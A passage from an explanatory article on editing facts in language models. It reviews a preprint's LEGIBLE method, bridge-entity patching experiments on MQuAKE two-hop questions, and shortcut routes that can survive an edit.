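The strongest evidence for this account comes from models that had learned the new fact but could not use it. Shi left the edited weights alone and, in the 213 questions, written as sentences to complete, replaced the hidden state at the end of the bridge phrase with the state for the new entity. Accuracy in Qwen2.5 7B rose from between 0.21 and 0.28, depending on the editing method, to 0.54 or 0.55. Accuracy reached 0.35 to 0.45 in Llama 3 8B and 0.45 to 0.51 in Qwen3 8B. It was at most 0.20 when Shi inserted the state for the old entity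 or an unrelated one.

The reverse test worked too. In models trained with LEGIBLE, inserting the old entity lowered accuracy from 0.51–0.53 to 0.12–0.31.

The inserted state comes from a sentence that contains no question about the country. This avoids the weakness of the Dallas swap, where the California features came from a prompt whose answer was already Sacramento. The state for Latvia may include some information about its president, capital and language, but which of these the model gives still depends on the question. The result therefore supports staged composition in the sense that, with the correct bridge entity in the right layers, the rest of the model can often reach the new answer.

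It also explains some of the wrong answers. One MQuAKE edit makes Lipnitskaya a citizen of Latvia, and a test prompt asks for the official language of her country. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 7B answered "Latvia", the new bridge entity. After CaKE, it answered "Russian", which follows from the old bridge entity. After LEGIBLE, it correctly answered "Latvian".

### Known entities and invented ones

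The study is a preprint by a single author, so other researchers still need to check these results. In most of its MQuAKE experiments, each edit has its own LoRA matrices, which avoids conflicts between edits. When Qwen2.5 7B learned 213 known facts together, LEGIBLE raised accuracy on questions with new second hops from 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.89 when the model learned them one at a time.

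LEGIBLE also damages neighbouring knowledge. In Qwen2.5 7B, it preserved 66% of the correct answers about other subjects of the same relation, compared with 42% for fine-tuning and 98% for AlphaEdit. On a separate set of 100 cases, training with 30 neighbours instead of three raised LEGIBLE's figure from 64% to 80%.

These experiments are also limited because every bridge entity was already familiar to the model, even in the test on data from Balesni and colleagues, which links invented people to real entities. On 1,380 two-hop questions, Llama 3 8B reached 49% accuracy with LEGIBLE, compared with 17% with fine-tuning. When the question named the real entity directly, the model reached 67%.

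That is considerable progress on chains with one invented fact and one real one, but it leaves open the case that gave the two-hop curse its name, in which both facts are invented. Suppose Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. LEGIBLE would pull "Russ's spouse" towards the state that the unedited model produces for "This is about Hay". But the unedited model has no information about this Hay, so that state may contain nothing the second hop can use. An obvious next experiment is to teach the model Hay's birthplace, take the target state from that updated model, and then teach it who Russ's spouse is.

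### Old routes that survive an edit

There is good evidence that editing one route to an answer can leave others intact. *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2024) attributes about 20% of failures in multi-hop editing to direct links between the source entity and the answer. These links were stronger when the two entities often appeared together in training text. Erasing the neurons responsible for the links significantly reduced these failures.

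Li and colleagues estimated a smaller share for unedited models. In their sample of two-hop mistakes, 12% came from shortcuts such as linking an Italian footballer directly to Italy when asked for the home country of his sport. In 36%, the model gave the bridge entity as its answer.

Direct links cannot be the main obstacle in the 213 questions that Shi tested, because replacing the bridge entity roughly doubled the accuracy of fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B while leaving every such link in place. But about 45% of the answers were still wrong. The unedited models knew 86% to 91% of the second facts, so missing knowledge would explain at most about 14 of those 45 percentage points. Direct links may explain some of the remaining 31, as may weak second hops and replacing the entity at only one layer.

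The attention-blocking experiment suggests that models can also reach the answer by other routes. Even when Shi blocked attention to the end of the bridge phrase from early layers onwards, the unedited models kept more than half of their correct answers. They may have used information from other words in the phrase, or linked the source directly to the answer. An edit that changed only the state at the end of the phrase could leave either route intact.

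LEGIBLE does not show how well a local edit can overcome these routes, because it trains matrices in every layer. Although it targets the bridge state at one layer, its training may also weaken old links and change second copies of the fact elsewhere. AlphaEdit and PMET make more local changes, but they work much less well when the edited fact is the second hop than when it is the first.

An editor who changes Lipnitskaya's citizenship and wants the model's related answers to change with it therefore has to check more than the new fact. The edited model should name Latvia's president as her head of state and give Latvia as the country of the 2014 champion. It should also stop linking her to Putin, but still give Russia as the country of her former teammates.
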